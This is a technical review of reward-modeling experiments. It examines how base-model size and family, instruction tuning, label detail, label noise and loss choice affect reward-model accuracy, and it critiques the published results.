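Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, compared 40 language models with between 0.5 and 10.3 billion parameters as starting points for reward models. They trained all of them on HelpSteer2 and searched for a suitable learning rate for each one. These are the RewardBench scores of some of the families when trained on absolute ratings:

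| Family | Up to 0.6B | 1–2B | 2.5–4B | 7–9.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 | 62.6 | 63.0 | 74.4 | 75.2 |
| Qwen2 | 61.9 | 72.9 | – | 81.0 |
| Qwen2.5 | 59.0 | 78.6 | 80.8 | 86.5 |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | – | 67.8 | 77.7 | 83.2 |
| Falcon3 | – | 53.9 | 75.2 | 82.7 |
| Gemma 2 | – | – | 78.0 | 88.1 |

Accuracy rises with size in every family, but unevenly. In Qwen2.5, it rose 19.6 points from 0.5B to 1.5B and another 7.9 points from 1.5B to 7B. In Qwen1.5, most of the improvement came between 1.8B and 4B. Models may need a minimum size to learn the task properly, but that size seems to depend on the family.

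Differences between families are about as large as those between sizes. Among models with 7 to 8.6 billion parameters, scores ranged from 72.4 to 86.5, a 14-point range that is greater than the gain from roughly tripling the size of Gemma 2. Three successive generations of Qwen scored 75.2, 81.0 and 86.5 at about 7 billion parameters, and the newest generation's 1.5B model beat the oldest's 7B model. Most of these families date from 2024, so the exact scores may be a poor guide to current models.

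Instruction tuning has a similar effect. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 72.9, and the instruction-tuned version, which is the same size, scored 83.2. Another developer's version reached 84.2 after learning from example responses, but fell to 81.6 after preference training and 80.2 after reinforcement learning. If a study compares a small model at one of these stages with a large model at another, the effect of post-training could look like an effect of size.

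Even models in the same family can differ in more than size. All the Qwen2.5 models were trained on 18 trillion tokens of text, but the larger Gemma 2 model was trained on 8 trillion and the smaller one on only 2 trillion. Some of the 10-point difference between the two Gemma 2 models may come from the extra text.

Ahrabian and colleagues built a formula that predicts reward-model scores from parameter count and four test scores covering coding, safety and following instructions. Its average error was 3.2%, which fell to 1.7% when they added estimates of what text each model had seen in pre-training. Parameter count helps predict accuracy, but it works much better alongside measures of what the language model has already learned.

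These differences are many times larger than the 1.2-point gain from the scaled loss at 70 billion parameters, so they could easily hide an interaction if the small and large models came from different families.

### Ratings and binary comparisons of the same responses

The other experiments on size used the same kind of label for every model. Ahrabian and colleagues come closer to testing how size and label type interact, because they trained each model twice. One version learned from binary comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss, and the other learned to predict the five HelpSteer2 ratings, including helpfulness and correctness, which were then combined into one score. These ratings show how far apart two responses are, although they are absolute scores rather than graded comparisons or rankings.

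Across all the models, ratings gave much better results than comparisons. The following table shows by how many RewardBench points, at two sizes in each of seven families:

| Family | Smaller model | Gain from ratings | Larger model | Gain from ratings | Change with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 2.5B | 2.8 | 8.5B | 14.7 | +11.9 |
| Gemma 1.1 | 2.5B | 3.7 | 8.5B | 14.2 | +10.5 |
| Gemma 2 | 2.6B | 8.1 | 9.2B | 15.8 | +7.7 |
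| Yi 1.5 | 6.1B | 11.0 | 8.8B | 17.1 | +6.1 |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | 1.2B | 12.2 | 8.0B | 14.5 | +2.3 |
| Qwen2.5 | 3.1B | 10.3 | 7.6B | 10.4 | +0.1 |
| Phi-3 | 3.8B | 22.1 | 7.4B | −1.7 | −23.8 |

These results give some support to the idea that larger models benefit more from detailed labels, but the pattern differs between families. The gain clearly grew with size in four families, but three of those are generations of Gemma. It changed little in Qwen2.5 and disappeared in Phi-3. The Llama trend isn't steady, since the 3.2B model gained 20.8 points, more than the next smaller and next larger Llama models.

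Ahrabian and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from their results. They say that the gap is much smaller for stronger models, such as Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The Gemma figures don't fit this claim, because ratings helped the 9B model almost twice as much as the 2B model.

The rating and comparison models differed in more than their labels, so neither interpretation is reliable. The rating models trained on their data twice, and the comparison models only once. The researchers also chose how to weight the rating models' five ratings by testing combinations on binary comparisons from the validation set, so these models' final scores used both kinds of label.

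The comparison models also seem to have trained badly. On RewardBench's ordinary chat questions, which are easy for most reward models, the 1.2B Llama model scored 57.0% when trained on comparisons and 93.3% when trained on ratings. A lack of detail in the labels is unlikely to explain a score that close to guessing. At 64 pairs per step, one pass through the 6,766 HelpSteer2 pairs takes only about 106 steps, which may have been too few.

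In the WorldPM experiments, a 7B Qwen2.5 model fine-tuned on binary comparisons derived from the HelpSteer2 ratings averaged 81.1% across RewardBench's four categories before any correction for style. In the study by Ahrabian and colleagues, a 7B model trained on binary comparisons scored 76.1%, and one trained on ratings scored 86.5%. By this rough comparison, up to half of the apparent gain from ratings at this size could come from the training recipe and the source of the binary labels. The HelpSteer2 researchers found that training on binary comparisons and training on ratings performed similarly at about 70 billion parameters.

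A fairer test would use the difference between two helpfulness ratings as the graded label and the sign of that difference as the binary label. Reward models for both label types could then train on the same pairs for the same number of steps, with the learning rate and loss tuned separately at each model size.

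## The 2021 study that compared ranked and binary tasks across model sizes

The idea that ranked preferences suit larger models probably goes back to *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), in which Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic compared three training methods across a wide range of model sizes. They found that "ranked preference modelling" did much better than imitation and often improved faster with size, while "binary discrimination" performed and scaled about as well as imitation. But in every task, the models learned from pairs that showed only which of two samples was better. The ranked tasks therefore did not have richer labels, and the result does not show that richer labels help larger models more.

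### Seven sizes and nine tasks

The study used seven language models from one family, ranging from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each roughly four times as large as the one before. Few later studies of reward models cover such a wide range within one family.

For imitation, the researchers trained a language model to predict the text of only the better sample in each pair. They tested it on new pairs by checking whether it gave the better sample a higher probability. For ranked preference modelling and binary discrimination, they trained a scalar reward model on both samples with the Bradley–Terry loss, so these two methods differed only in the task.

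| Task | What the model has to judge | Category in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Learn to Summarize | Which of two summaries people preferred | Ranked |
| HellaSwag | Which ending best fits a described event | Ranked |
| Utilitarianism | Which of two scenarios is more pleasant for the person in it | Ranked |
| Code correctness | Whether a Python function works | Binary |
| Lambada | Which word completes a passage | Binary |
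| Commonsense morality | Whether an action is morally acceptable | Binary |
| Deontology | Whether a claim about a duty or an exemption is reasonable | Binary |
| Justice | Whether a claim about fair treatment is reasonable | Binary |
| Virtue ethics | Whether a character shows a given trait | Binary |

Askell and colleagues classed a task as binary if each sample was right or wrong, and as ranked if quality was a matter of degree. Summarization is ranked, for example, because no summary is uniquely correct but one of two is usually better. The boundary is not always clear. They classed HellaSwag as ranked, even though it marks one ending as correct and the others as wrong, because the marked ending is only the most sensible of those on offer. They paired that ending with one wrong ending chosen at random, so even this task never gave the model a ranking of three or more.

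On the ranked tasks, the reward models clearly beat imitation, and their lead often grew with model size. On the binary tasks, the two methods usually had similar accuracy and improved at a similar rate. Askell and colleagues plotted the results for each task but did not print the accuracies, so readers can only estimate the gains from the curves.

### Why imitation does worse on ranked tasks

Askell and colleagues consider the result intuitive. A developer who wants a model to imitate only the best samples has to discard most of the data. Otherwise, the model also learns to imitate mediocre ones.

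If the training data for the question about the seasons contains two pairs, A over B and B over D, imitation trains on the winners, A and B, as equally good examples. The imitation model never learns that A is better than B, although the first label records this preference. A reward model learns from both labels. If the task is instead to tell correct explanations from incorrect ones, every winner is correct, and imitation has a consistent target.

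This may also explain the effect of size. A larger imitation model can copy its examples more closely, but if many of them are mediocre, this does not make it much better at recognising the best ones.

A later study offers some evidence on whether the advantage over imitation keeps growing with model size. *Asking for What Was Never Requested* (2026), a study of AI agents that act on needs the user has not stated, measured how much preference training improved ranking accuracy over an imitation-trained starting point. The gain was no larger at 32 billion parameters than at 8 billion. But the study did not test the two sizes against each other, and its task is much narrower than the nine from 2021.

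### Why the result does not isolate the labels

The 2021 study compared each reward model with imitation on the same task, not with a reward model that had different labels. Ranked preference modelling can scale better than imitation without scaling better than binary discrimination. These invented accuracies fit the published pattern:

| Invented accuracies (%) | Small model | Large model | Improvement |
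|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked task, imitation | 55 | 60 | 5 |
| Ranked task, reward model | 60 | 75 | 15 |
| Binary task, imitation | 62 | 80 | 18 |
| Binary task, reward model | 63 | 81 | 18 |

The reward model's lead over imitation grows from 5 points to 15 on the ranked task but stays at 1 point on the binary task. The reward model improves by 15 points on the ranked task and 18 on the binary task, so its lead grows only on the ranked task mostly because imitation improves much less there.

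Even a direct comparison of the reward models' curves would mix the effect of the labels with that of the tasks. Judging code requires different knowledge from judging summaries, and the tasks also differ in scoring and in the amount of training data. In the standard version of the justice, deontology and virtue tasks, a model gets credit only if it judges a whole group of related examples correctly. If its errors are independent, a 10-point rise in accuracy on single examples, from 80% to 90%, becomes a 25-point rise on groups of four, from 41% to 66%.

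The word "binary" is also confusing because it is used for two kinds of label. In binary discrimination, each response is labelled correct or incorrect on its own. A binary comparison records only which of two responses was preferred, so the other response isn't necessarily bad and may win its next comparison. The ordinary two-way choices that developers collect for RLHF are binary comparisons, but most of them would count as ranked preference modelling in the 2021 study.

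The study supports training a reward model on binary comparisons, rather than imitating the preferred responses, when quality is a matter of degree. It also suggests that this choice matters more for larger models. It does not test whether labels such as "much better" or rankings of four responses would add anything, because the reward models never received such labels.

A better test would keep the task and the pairs fixed. The summarisation task would have suited this well because it had about 64,000 pairs for training and 29,000 for testing, enough to measure small differences in accuracy. If annotators had graded every pair, the researchers could have trained each of the seven models twice, once with the grades and once without.

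### Binary and ranked pre-training

The study's second set of experiments comes closer to such a test, because it uses the same forum data in two formats. Askell and colleagues wanted to reduce the number of human judgements a reward model needs, so they added a stage called preference model pre-training between ordinary language-model training and training on the final task. In this stage, the model learned from a large set of comparisons from StackExchange, Reddit and Wikipedia edits. It then trained on a small number of pairs from the task itself.

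For StackExchange, the researchers gave each answer a score based on its votes:

score = log2(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the person who asked the question accepted the answer.

An answer with 7 upvotes scores 3, and one with 100 upvotes scores 7. Answers with a negative number of upvotes score −1. The scores indicated how much better one answer was than another, but the training pairs recorded only which one scored higher.

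With 500 pairs from the final task, pre-training helped models with more than about 1 billion parameters. Extra preference data therefore helped larger models more here, although it provided more comparisons rather than finer ones. Ahrabian and colleagues found that a newer small model can beat a much larger old one, so the threshold of 1 billion is probably out of date.

Askell and colleagues then compared two versions of the pre-training data. The ranked version trained the model to score the better answer above the worse one. To make the binary version, they turned each pair, such as A over B, into two new ones by adding a tag to the text:

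- "GOOD: A" over "BAD: A"
- "BAD: B" over "GOOD: B"

In the binary version, the model learns which tag belongs on each answer instead of comparing A with B. This version transferred better to the final tasks, by about 5% with 500 pairs and 2% with 5,000, although the abstract's praise for ranked preference modelling might lead a reader to expect the opposite.

The tags change what the model learns. If the pre-training data contains all six pairs from the ranking A, B, C, D, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the gap between each response's GOOD and BAD versions equals ln(wins / losses) for that response.

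| Response | Pairs won | Pairs lost | Score with GOOD minus score with BAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | Rises without limit |
| B | 2 | 1 | 0.69 |
| C | 1 | 2 | −0.69 |
| D | 0 | 3 | Falls without limit |

The model learns how often each response wins but not which responses it beat. This removes some information about individual comparisons, so something else must explain the better transfer. Ranked pre-training may teach the model an order based on forum users' tastes, part of which it has to unlearn when annotators want something else. The binary version never teaches the model to score untagged answers, so there may be less to unlearn. The conversion also creates twice as many comparisons, and any extra training that came with them could explain part of the gain.

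Later work supports the idea that predicting wins can be as useful as comparing responses directly. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) compared Bradley–Terry reward models with classifiers that predict whether a single response wins, which is the same objective as the tagged version without the tags. The researchers used both kinds of model to choose the best of 500 responses and measured the improvement with a strong "gold" reward model that stands in for human judgement. The classifiers generally did better across several base models. They are also simpler to build because they work with standard classification algorithms.

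Neither result reveals much about how the value of label format changes with model size. Askell and colleagues do not state which model size their 5% and 2% figures refer to. If the binary version's advantage shrank as models grew, ranked pre-training might still be better for the largest ones. The figures also apply to a first stage of training on noisy forum votes. Labels from careful annotators who grade responses to the final task could have a very different value.

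The terminology has also affected later experiments. Wang and colleagues cited the 2021 result when they chose binary labels for WorldPM. That result concerns the tagged version, but their pairs of forum answers correspond to the ranked one, because the model learned to score one answer above another.

### The 2022 follow-up

The same group's next study, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), kept the seven model sizes and the pre-training stage but replaced the nine tasks with about 140,000 comparisons from conversations with AI models. Annotators chose the more helpful of two responses or, when they were trying to provoke bad behaviour, the more harmful one.

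Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of model size, so each fourfold increase in parameters added about the same number of percentage points. The trend was more regular for helpfulness or harmlessness alone than for a mixture of the two, and it was less regular on some other data, including the summarisation comparisons. Summaries had been the 2021 study's clearest example of a ranked task, so even tasks that fit the ranked category best may not improve smoothly with size.

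Bai and colleagues did not repeat the contrast between ranked and binary tasks. In their discussion, they cite the earlier study as showing that preference modelling "based on ranked comparisons scales better than many other techniques". A reader who sees only this sentence could easily take "ranked comparisons" to mean rankings of several responses, but each comparison was between two.

One of their experiments shows that a model's size can affect how it responds to weights in the loss. The researchers had fewer harmlessness comparisons than helpfulness comparisons, so they gave the harmlessness ones more weight. Raising the weight from 1 to 10 increased the error rate on helpfulness by 7.4% for the 13-million-parameter model, but by only 1.5% for the 52-billion-parameter one. The scaled loss for graded comparisons also gives some pairs more weight than others. If small models are as sensitive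 to those weights, they may lose more accuracy on slight preferences than large models do when strong preferences count for more. That would make graded labels look more useful for large models, although a different loss might remove the difference.

The follow-up also gives a reason to expect only modest gains from grades. The reward models trained on helpfulness alone were very well calibrated, meaning the gap between two rewards closely predicted how often annotators would choose the higher-scoring response. The models learned this from binary labels, so a grade that only estimates the share of annotators who would agree may add little information, at least for responses similar to the training data. The models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly underconfident, so grades might have added more there.

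Bai and colleagues could have tested this directly, since they had graded comparisons and seven sizes of model from one family. Their annotation interface let people grade the strength of each preference, but the researchers used the grades only to discard comparisons with the weakest grade. They treated the rest as binary and weighted them equally. The paper does not compare reward models trained with and without the grades.

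## Experiments that vary label detail at different model sizes

*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* comes close to directly measuring how model size and label detail interact. It tests two model sizes and four levels of label detail, but the models come from different families, and a larger reward model supplied the grades. Other researchers have varied label noise, the number of labels or the detail of a reward at more than one model size, which gives less direct evidence.

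### Simulated grades at 1 and 2 billion parameters

The researchers trained Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B on about 76,000 response pairs. The original data set had only binary labels, so they scored the responses with a 27-billion-parameter gold reward model and turned each difference in score into a probability:

p = σ((gold reward of A − gold reward of B) / 6.67).

They then made four versions of the labels. One version used p itself. The binary version was a random draw that favoured A with probability p. The three-level and five-level versions used the unbiased construction described earlier, in which each label is one of the two levels nearest to p. All four versions went into the same soft-label loss. These are the RewardBench accuracies, averaged over five runs:

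| Labels | Llama, 1B (%) | Gemma, 2B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 76.7 | 82.4 |
| Three levels | 80.2 | 85.8 |
| Five levels | 81.0 | 85.8 |
| Exact probability | 81.9 | 87.0 |

Finer labels helped both models, and most of the improvement came from adding a third level. Whether finer labels helped the larger model more depends on the unit of measurement. The next table compares five-level labels with binary labels in three ways. The log-odds of an accuracy a are ln(a / (1 − a)), the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones.

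| Measure of the label gain | Llama, 1B | Gemma, 2B | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 4.33 | 3.47 | −0.86 |
| Share of errors removed | 18.6% | 19.7% | +1.1 points |
| Log-odds | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.00 |

Five-level labels gave the smaller model a larger gain in points but removed a slightly greater share of the larger model's errors. The gains were equal in log-odds, because the labels multiplied the ratio of right to wrong answers by 1.3 for both models. Exact probabilities helped Llama more in points (5.3, versus 4.6 for Gemma) but Gemma more in log-odds (0.36, versus 0.32 for Llama).

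Even the difference in points could be due to chance. Llama's accuracy varied by only about 0.1 points between runs, but Gemma's varied by about 1.0. With five runs for each kind of label, the interaction of −0.86 has a standard error of roughly 0.7.

The models also differ in family: Gemma 2 2B has about twice as many parameters as Llama 3.2 1B, but it was also pre-trained differently. The gold reward model was built on Gemma 2, so its preferences may have been easier for the Gemma reward model to learn. Either effect could hide a real interaction between model size and label detail or create a false one.

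### Why the simulated gains are so large

Gains of 3 to 4 points are much larger than the 0 to 1.2 points that graded labels added at 70 billion parameters in HelpSteer2. Much of the difference probably comes from how the researchers made the binary labels.

Suppose the gold reward model scores A above B by 4. Dividing by 6.67 and applying the logistic function gives a probability of 0.65, so the binary label favours B, the wrong response, 35% of the time. The three-level label is 1 with probability 0.29 and 0.5 with probability 0.71, and the five-level label is either 0.8 or 0.5. Neither ever favours B, so in this experiment graded labels remove all the noise that comes from favouring the wrong response. Real grades would remove less of it, because a real annotator can call the wrong response "slightly better".

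The benefit of finer labels also depends on the divisor, because a smaller one would have left less noise for them to remove. With no divisor, a gap of 4 would give a probability of 0.98, and only 2% of binary labels for such a pair would be wrong. The researchers reasonably chose 6.67 so that most probabilities would lie near 0.6 or 0.7, because UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2 contain many mild preferences.

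The training settings may have favoured the finer labels too. The researchers chose the learning rate and batch size by how well the models did when trained on exact probabilities. A model learning from noisy binary labels might need different settings, such as fewer passes through the data, to avoid memorising incorrect labels.

On held-out pairs from the training data set, five levels added only 0.4 points for Llama and 0.03 for Gemma, with both models already above 93%. The gain on RewardBench must therefore come from examples unlike the training data. Perhaps models trained on noisy labels could still rank familiar kinds of response correctly, but the noise did more harm to their accuracy on unfamiliar ones. A developer who tested only on held-out pairs would conclude that finer labels barely help at either size.

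A second experiment in the same paper supports the idea that wrong binary labels explain much of the gain. The researchers fixed the number of training pairs at 32,768 and varied the share that were ties. They took both kinds of pair from the three-level labels, so the non-tied pairs should all have had the better response marked as preferred.

| Share of ties | Llama, RewardBench (%) | Gemma, RewardBench (%) | Llama, held-out pairs (%) | Gemma, held-out pairs (%) |
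|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6 | 83.2 | 92.2 | 93.6 |
| 25% | 76.7 | 84.9 | 93.4 | 94.7 |
| 50% | 75.5 | 82.8 | 93.4 | 95.3 |
| 75% | 77.5 | 82.4 | 92.7 | 95.2 |

Ties made no consistent difference on RewardBench, where the standard deviation between runs was as high as 1.8 points. On held-out pairs, the best mixture added 1.2 points for Llama and 1.7 for Gemma. This weakly suggests that Gemma, the larger model, used ties better, but the mixtures contained different response pairs, so the improvement isn't a label gain as defined here. Both models failed completely when trained only on ties, because giving every response the same reward fits all the labels.

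### A different loss removes most of the gain

The researchers repeated the first experiment for Llama with a hinge loss, which stops rewarding a wider gap once the gap reaches a chosen size. With that size set at 2, the loss for a pair is

loss = p × max(0, 2 − Δ) + (1 − p) × max(0, 2 + Δ),

where Δ is the reward gap and p is the label. Accuracy on RewardBench was 75.8% with binary labels and 76.6% with five levels. The label gain fell from 4.3 points to 0.8, a change four times as large as the difference between the Llama and Gemma models.

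One possible reason is that, for any label between 0.5 and 1, the hinge loss is lowest when Δ is exactly 2. Pairs labelled 0.65 and 0.95 therefore have the same target, whereas the soft-label loss gives them targets of 0.6 and 2.9. The hinge loss still benefits from less noise, but it does not teach the reward model how strong each preference is. The researchers also tried only four values for the chosen size, so better tuning might have helped.

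The hinge loss was not tested on Gemma. The interaction would have been strongly positive if the loss's gain had stayed at 3.5 points there, and close to its original value if the gain had fallen to zero. A result from one loss at two sizes is therefore weak evidence about larger models in general.

### A graded reward for ranking videos

The clearest case of extra label detail helping only the larger model comes from a recommendation system. In *Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained language models from one family, with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, to rank short videos. For each user, the model receives codes for 64 videos from the user's history and 30 candidates. It writes out its reasoning, then lists the ten best candidates. Exactly one candidate is a video the user went on to watch at length, like, follow or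 forward.

Both models first learned to imitate rankings from a stronger AI system. Tang and colleagues then trained them further with reinforcement learning, using one of two rewards. The binary reward was 1 if the right video came first and 0 otherwise. The graded reward also gave partial credit for places two to five:

| Place of the right video | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 or lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
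| Binary reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Graded reward | 1 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0 |

They tested the models on 400 new users. The score is the average of the graded reward:

| Training | 1.7B | 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.225 | 0.237 |
| Imitation, then binary reward | 0.232 | 0.232 |
| Imitation, then graded reward | 0.231 | 0.277 |

At 8 billion parameters, the graded reward beat the binary one by 0.045, with a 95% interval of 0.013 to 0.077. At 1.7 billion, there was no difference. The two models had nearly the same score before reinforcement learning, so a difference in room for improvement can't explain this.

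A significant gain at only one of the two sizes does not establish an interaction between model size and label detail. The interval at 8 billion parameters implies a standard error of about 0.016. If the comparison at 1.7 billion were equally precise and independent, the interaction would be 0.046 with a standard error of 0.023, at the usual threshold for significance. The intervals also cover only variation between users, not variation between training runs, which is often large in reinforcement learning.

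The graded reward had an advantage in the test because it used the same formula as the test score. That advantage should have helped at both sizes, so it doesn't explain why only the larger model improved.

In another all-or-nothing method from the study, each model produced eight responses per prompt. Tang and colleagues kept at most one that put the right video first and trained the model to imitate it. This left the 1.7B model at 0.223, about where it started, but lowered the 8B model to 0.211. The type of training signal seems to have affected the larger model more, both when it helped and when it hurt.

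These results are only an analogy for reward models. Tang and colleagues used a formula to calculate rewards from users' behaviour, then trained the ranking model on those rewards, so no reward model had to learn from grades.

Reinforcement learning can also benefit from graded rewards in a way that reward-model training can't. The algorithm compares each response with the average of its group, so it learns nothing from a group whose responses all get the same reward. Suppose each of eight independent responses has a 10% chance of putting the right video first and a 35% chance of putting it in the top five. All eight get zero 43% of the time under a binary reward for first place, but only 3% of the time under a graded reward that also gives credit for the top five. A reward model trained on binary comparisons doesn't have this problem, because every pair affects its loss.

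### Label noise at different sizes

If finer labels help mainly by reducing noise, experiments that add noise to binary labels should give some indication of who benefits. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, reversed 30% of the labels in four preference data sets and trained reward models with 350 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. The table shows how much of its best accuracy each model kept:

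| Data set | OPT, 350M (%) | TinyLlama, 1B (%) | Llama 2, 7B (%) | Llama 2 Chat, 7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 88.6 | 90.1 | 78.9 | 92.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 95.0 | 95.4 | 93.3 | 93.6 |
| LMSYS Arena | 94.9 | 95.4 | 94.6 | 92.4 |
| SafeRLHF | 92.6 | 94.4 | 84.9 | 90.7 |
| Average | 92.8 | 93.8 | 87.9 | 92.4 |

Among the three models without chat training, the largest, a 7B model, lost the most on every data set. This is consistent with the idea that larger models fit more of the noise and so would gain more from cleaner labels. But the chat version of the 7B model lost about as much on average as the 350M model. Chat training made nearly as much difference as a twentyfold increase in size. The three sizes also come from three different model families.

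The percentages understate the losses because random guessing is right half the time. If a reward model's best accuracy were 70%, keeping 78.9% of it would leave an accuracy of about 55%, which is 5 points above chance instead of 20. A model with a higher best accuracy can also lose more before it reaches chance, which may exaggerate the loss for larger models.

Shen and colleagues found that accuracy usually held up until they had reversed 30% to 40% of the labels. Noise pulled the predicted probabilities towards 0.5 but didn't move most of them across it. This may also explain why, in the simulated-grade experiment, about a third of the binary labels could be wrong without much effect on held-out accuracy.

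On all four data sets, doubling the number of training pairs raised accuracy less for the 7B models than for the smaller ones, although removing noise had helped the 7B base model more. A model that needs few examples but memorises bad ones easily could show both effects. If so, a developer with a large reward model should spend money on better labels before buying more of them. This explanation remains a guess because it does not fit the chat model well.

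Shen and colleagues also tested whether reward models learn more from pairs of dissimilar responses. They compared a random sample of pairs with an equally large set of pairs whose responses differed clearly in content, as measured by a separate text-comparison model. The dissimilar pairs often helped the 350M model but made little difference at 1 billion parameters and above. Small models may therefore depend more on which pairs the developer selects. However, dissimilar content doesn't imply a strong preference, since two very different explanations of the seasons can be equally good.

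### Noisy and noiseless labels in one model family

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) avoided mixing model families by using only Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A 70-billion-parameter gold reward model provided the labels for up to 300,000 response pairs. In the noiseless labels, the preferred response was always the one with the higher gold reward. The noisy labels were sampled using Bradley–Terry probabilities, and 33.6% of them differed from the noiseless labels.

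They then used each reward model to choose the best of up to 8,192 responses to new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward it reached. This peak grew with the number of comparisons M approximately as

peak gain = a + b × √(ln M),

where a and b are constants fitted to each setting. The square root of the logarithm grows very slowly. It rises from 2.53 to 3.55 between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and doubling the number again adds only 0.10.

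| Reward model | Fit with noiseless labels (R²) | Fit with noisy labels (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.992 | 0.951 |
| 1.7B | 0.989 | 0.963 |
| 4B | 0.972 | Not tested |

The same curve fits well in all five settings, but R² measures only how closely the points follow the curve. Two models could both have an R² of 0.99 while one gained twice as much as the other from noiseless labels. Calculating the interaction requires the peak rewards for both kinds of label at each size. Aouad and colleagues also trained the 4B model only on noiseless labels, which leaves out the combination that matters most here.

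Their theory gives some reason to expect noise to matter less as data accumulates. They model the rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution and derive an upper limit on the gain from M comparisons, which is the same for noisy and noiseless labels. With enough comparisons, the gain can grow at the same leading rate with either kind of label, because each response appears in many comparisons and the errors average out.

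That proof requires comparing every response in a set with every other, but each response in the experiment appeared in only one pair, so the reward model had to average out errors by recognising similar responses. A larger model may do this better, which would reduce its need for clean labels, or it may memorise more of the errors. The theory doesn't cover the effect of model size because it doesn't limit what the reward model can learn.

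The fitted curve allows a rough calculation. If removing noise were worth having five times as many comparisons, the peak gain would rise by 0.30 × b with 600 comparisons and by 0.22 × b with 300,000, so the benefit would shrink only slowly as the data set grew. How the benefit changed with model size would depend mainly on b.

A good graded label would convey both which response is preferred and how strongly. Removing the noise from a binary label makes the preferred response clearer but hides the split in votes that shows how strong the preference is.

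### Annotator quality across six language models

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* describes more than 12,000 training runs. They cover Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, each with and without fine-tuning on example responses. The researchers combined these six models with six levels of annotation noise and four amounts of data, and repeated each setting five times. Gold reward models took the place of annotators.

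The simulated annotator chooses correctly with probability σ(β × gap), where the gap is the difference in gold reward and β measures the annotator's skill. If the rewards of a language model's responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the share of correct labels depends only on β × s:

| β × s | Correct labels (%) |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 67.5 |
| 1.4 | 72.5 |
| 2.0 | 77.8 |
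| 3.2 | 84.3 |

An annotator makes fewer mistakes when responses vary more in quality. If researchers comparing model sizes generate new responses with each language model, switching from a small model to a large one can therefore change the label noise, even if the annotator's skill stays the same. They might then attribute the effect of cleaner labels to the larger model. Using the same responses for every size avoids this.

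The design also separates the language model from the reward model. The reward models are lightweight and learn from embeddings (numerical summaries of text) without retraining a language model, so using a larger language model does not automatically make the reward model larger. The labels are binary at every noise level, so even a clear effect of language-model size would be evidence about label noise rather than label detail.

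### Ratings and preferences on the same responses

All of these experiments used simulated annotators, artificial noise or users' clicks. HelpSteer2 is more realistic because human annotators gave both ratings and graded preferences for the same responses, but Wang and colleagues compared the two only at 70 billion parameters. These are the RewardBench results for models that each started from the same language model:

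| Labels and loss | Overall (%) | Chat (%) | Difficult chat (%) | Safety (%) | Reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Preferences, plain loss | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Preferences, margin loss | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Preferences, scaled loss | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |

Ratings beat binary preferences by 1.5 points but beat graded preferences trained with the scaled loss by only 0.3. Wang and colleagues conclude that the label format matters little as long as the loss uses all the information in the labels. Their results support this for one model size, but they did not repeat the runs, so the differences could easily change.

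All three methods that use preference strength did better than the plain loss on safety and worse on reasoning. Information about preference strength may help with safety and hurt reasoning. But all three comparisons use the same plain model, so an unusual result for that model would produce the same pattern. Wang and colleagues also chose the best learning rate for each method, and the plain model's rate was higher than the other three.

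The 1.5-point advantage of ratings is much smaller than the 10 to 17 points that Ahrabian and colleagues found for most of their models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The gain may shrink sharply with size, but the smaller models trained on comparisons had done suspiciously badly, and the two studies used different training recipes. The origin of the binary labels can also affect the gap, since Wang and colleagues got poor results in early experiments with comparisons that they derived from ratings.

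HelpSteer2 includes written reasons for the preferences too. Wang and colleagues trained generative reward models to write these reasons before giving a verdict. The best of them scored 88.1, while a model that learned only the verdict scored 90.0. In *RM-R1*, by contrast, written judgements raised the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter model by 2.6 points. Strong AI systems wrote the *RM-R1* judgements in a structured format, while the HelpSteer2 annotators wrote freely. The quality of the added text may matter more than the difference between 32 and 70 billion parameters.

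### How close each experiment comes

This table also includes the two earlier studies, by Chittepu and colleagues and by Ahrabian and colleagues, that changed the information in the labels at more than one model size.

| Study | Model sizes | Labels or rewards compared | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* | 1B and 2B, different families | Binary and five levels | 27B gold reward model | Gains of 4.3 and 3.5 points, equal in log-odds |
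| Chittepu and colleagues | 3B and 8B | Binary and score differences | AI ratings | Gains of 2.0 and 2.1 points with a margin |
| Ahrabian and colleagues | 0.5B to 10B, many families | Binary and absolute ratings | Human annotators | Gain grew clearly with size in four of seven families |
| Wang and colleagues | 70B only | Binary, graded and absolute ratings | Human annotators | Gains of 0 to 1.2 points from grades and 1.5 from ratings |
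| Tang and colleagues | 1.7B and 8B, one family | Binary and graded rewards | Users' behaviour | No gain at 1.7B, gain of 0.045 at 8B |
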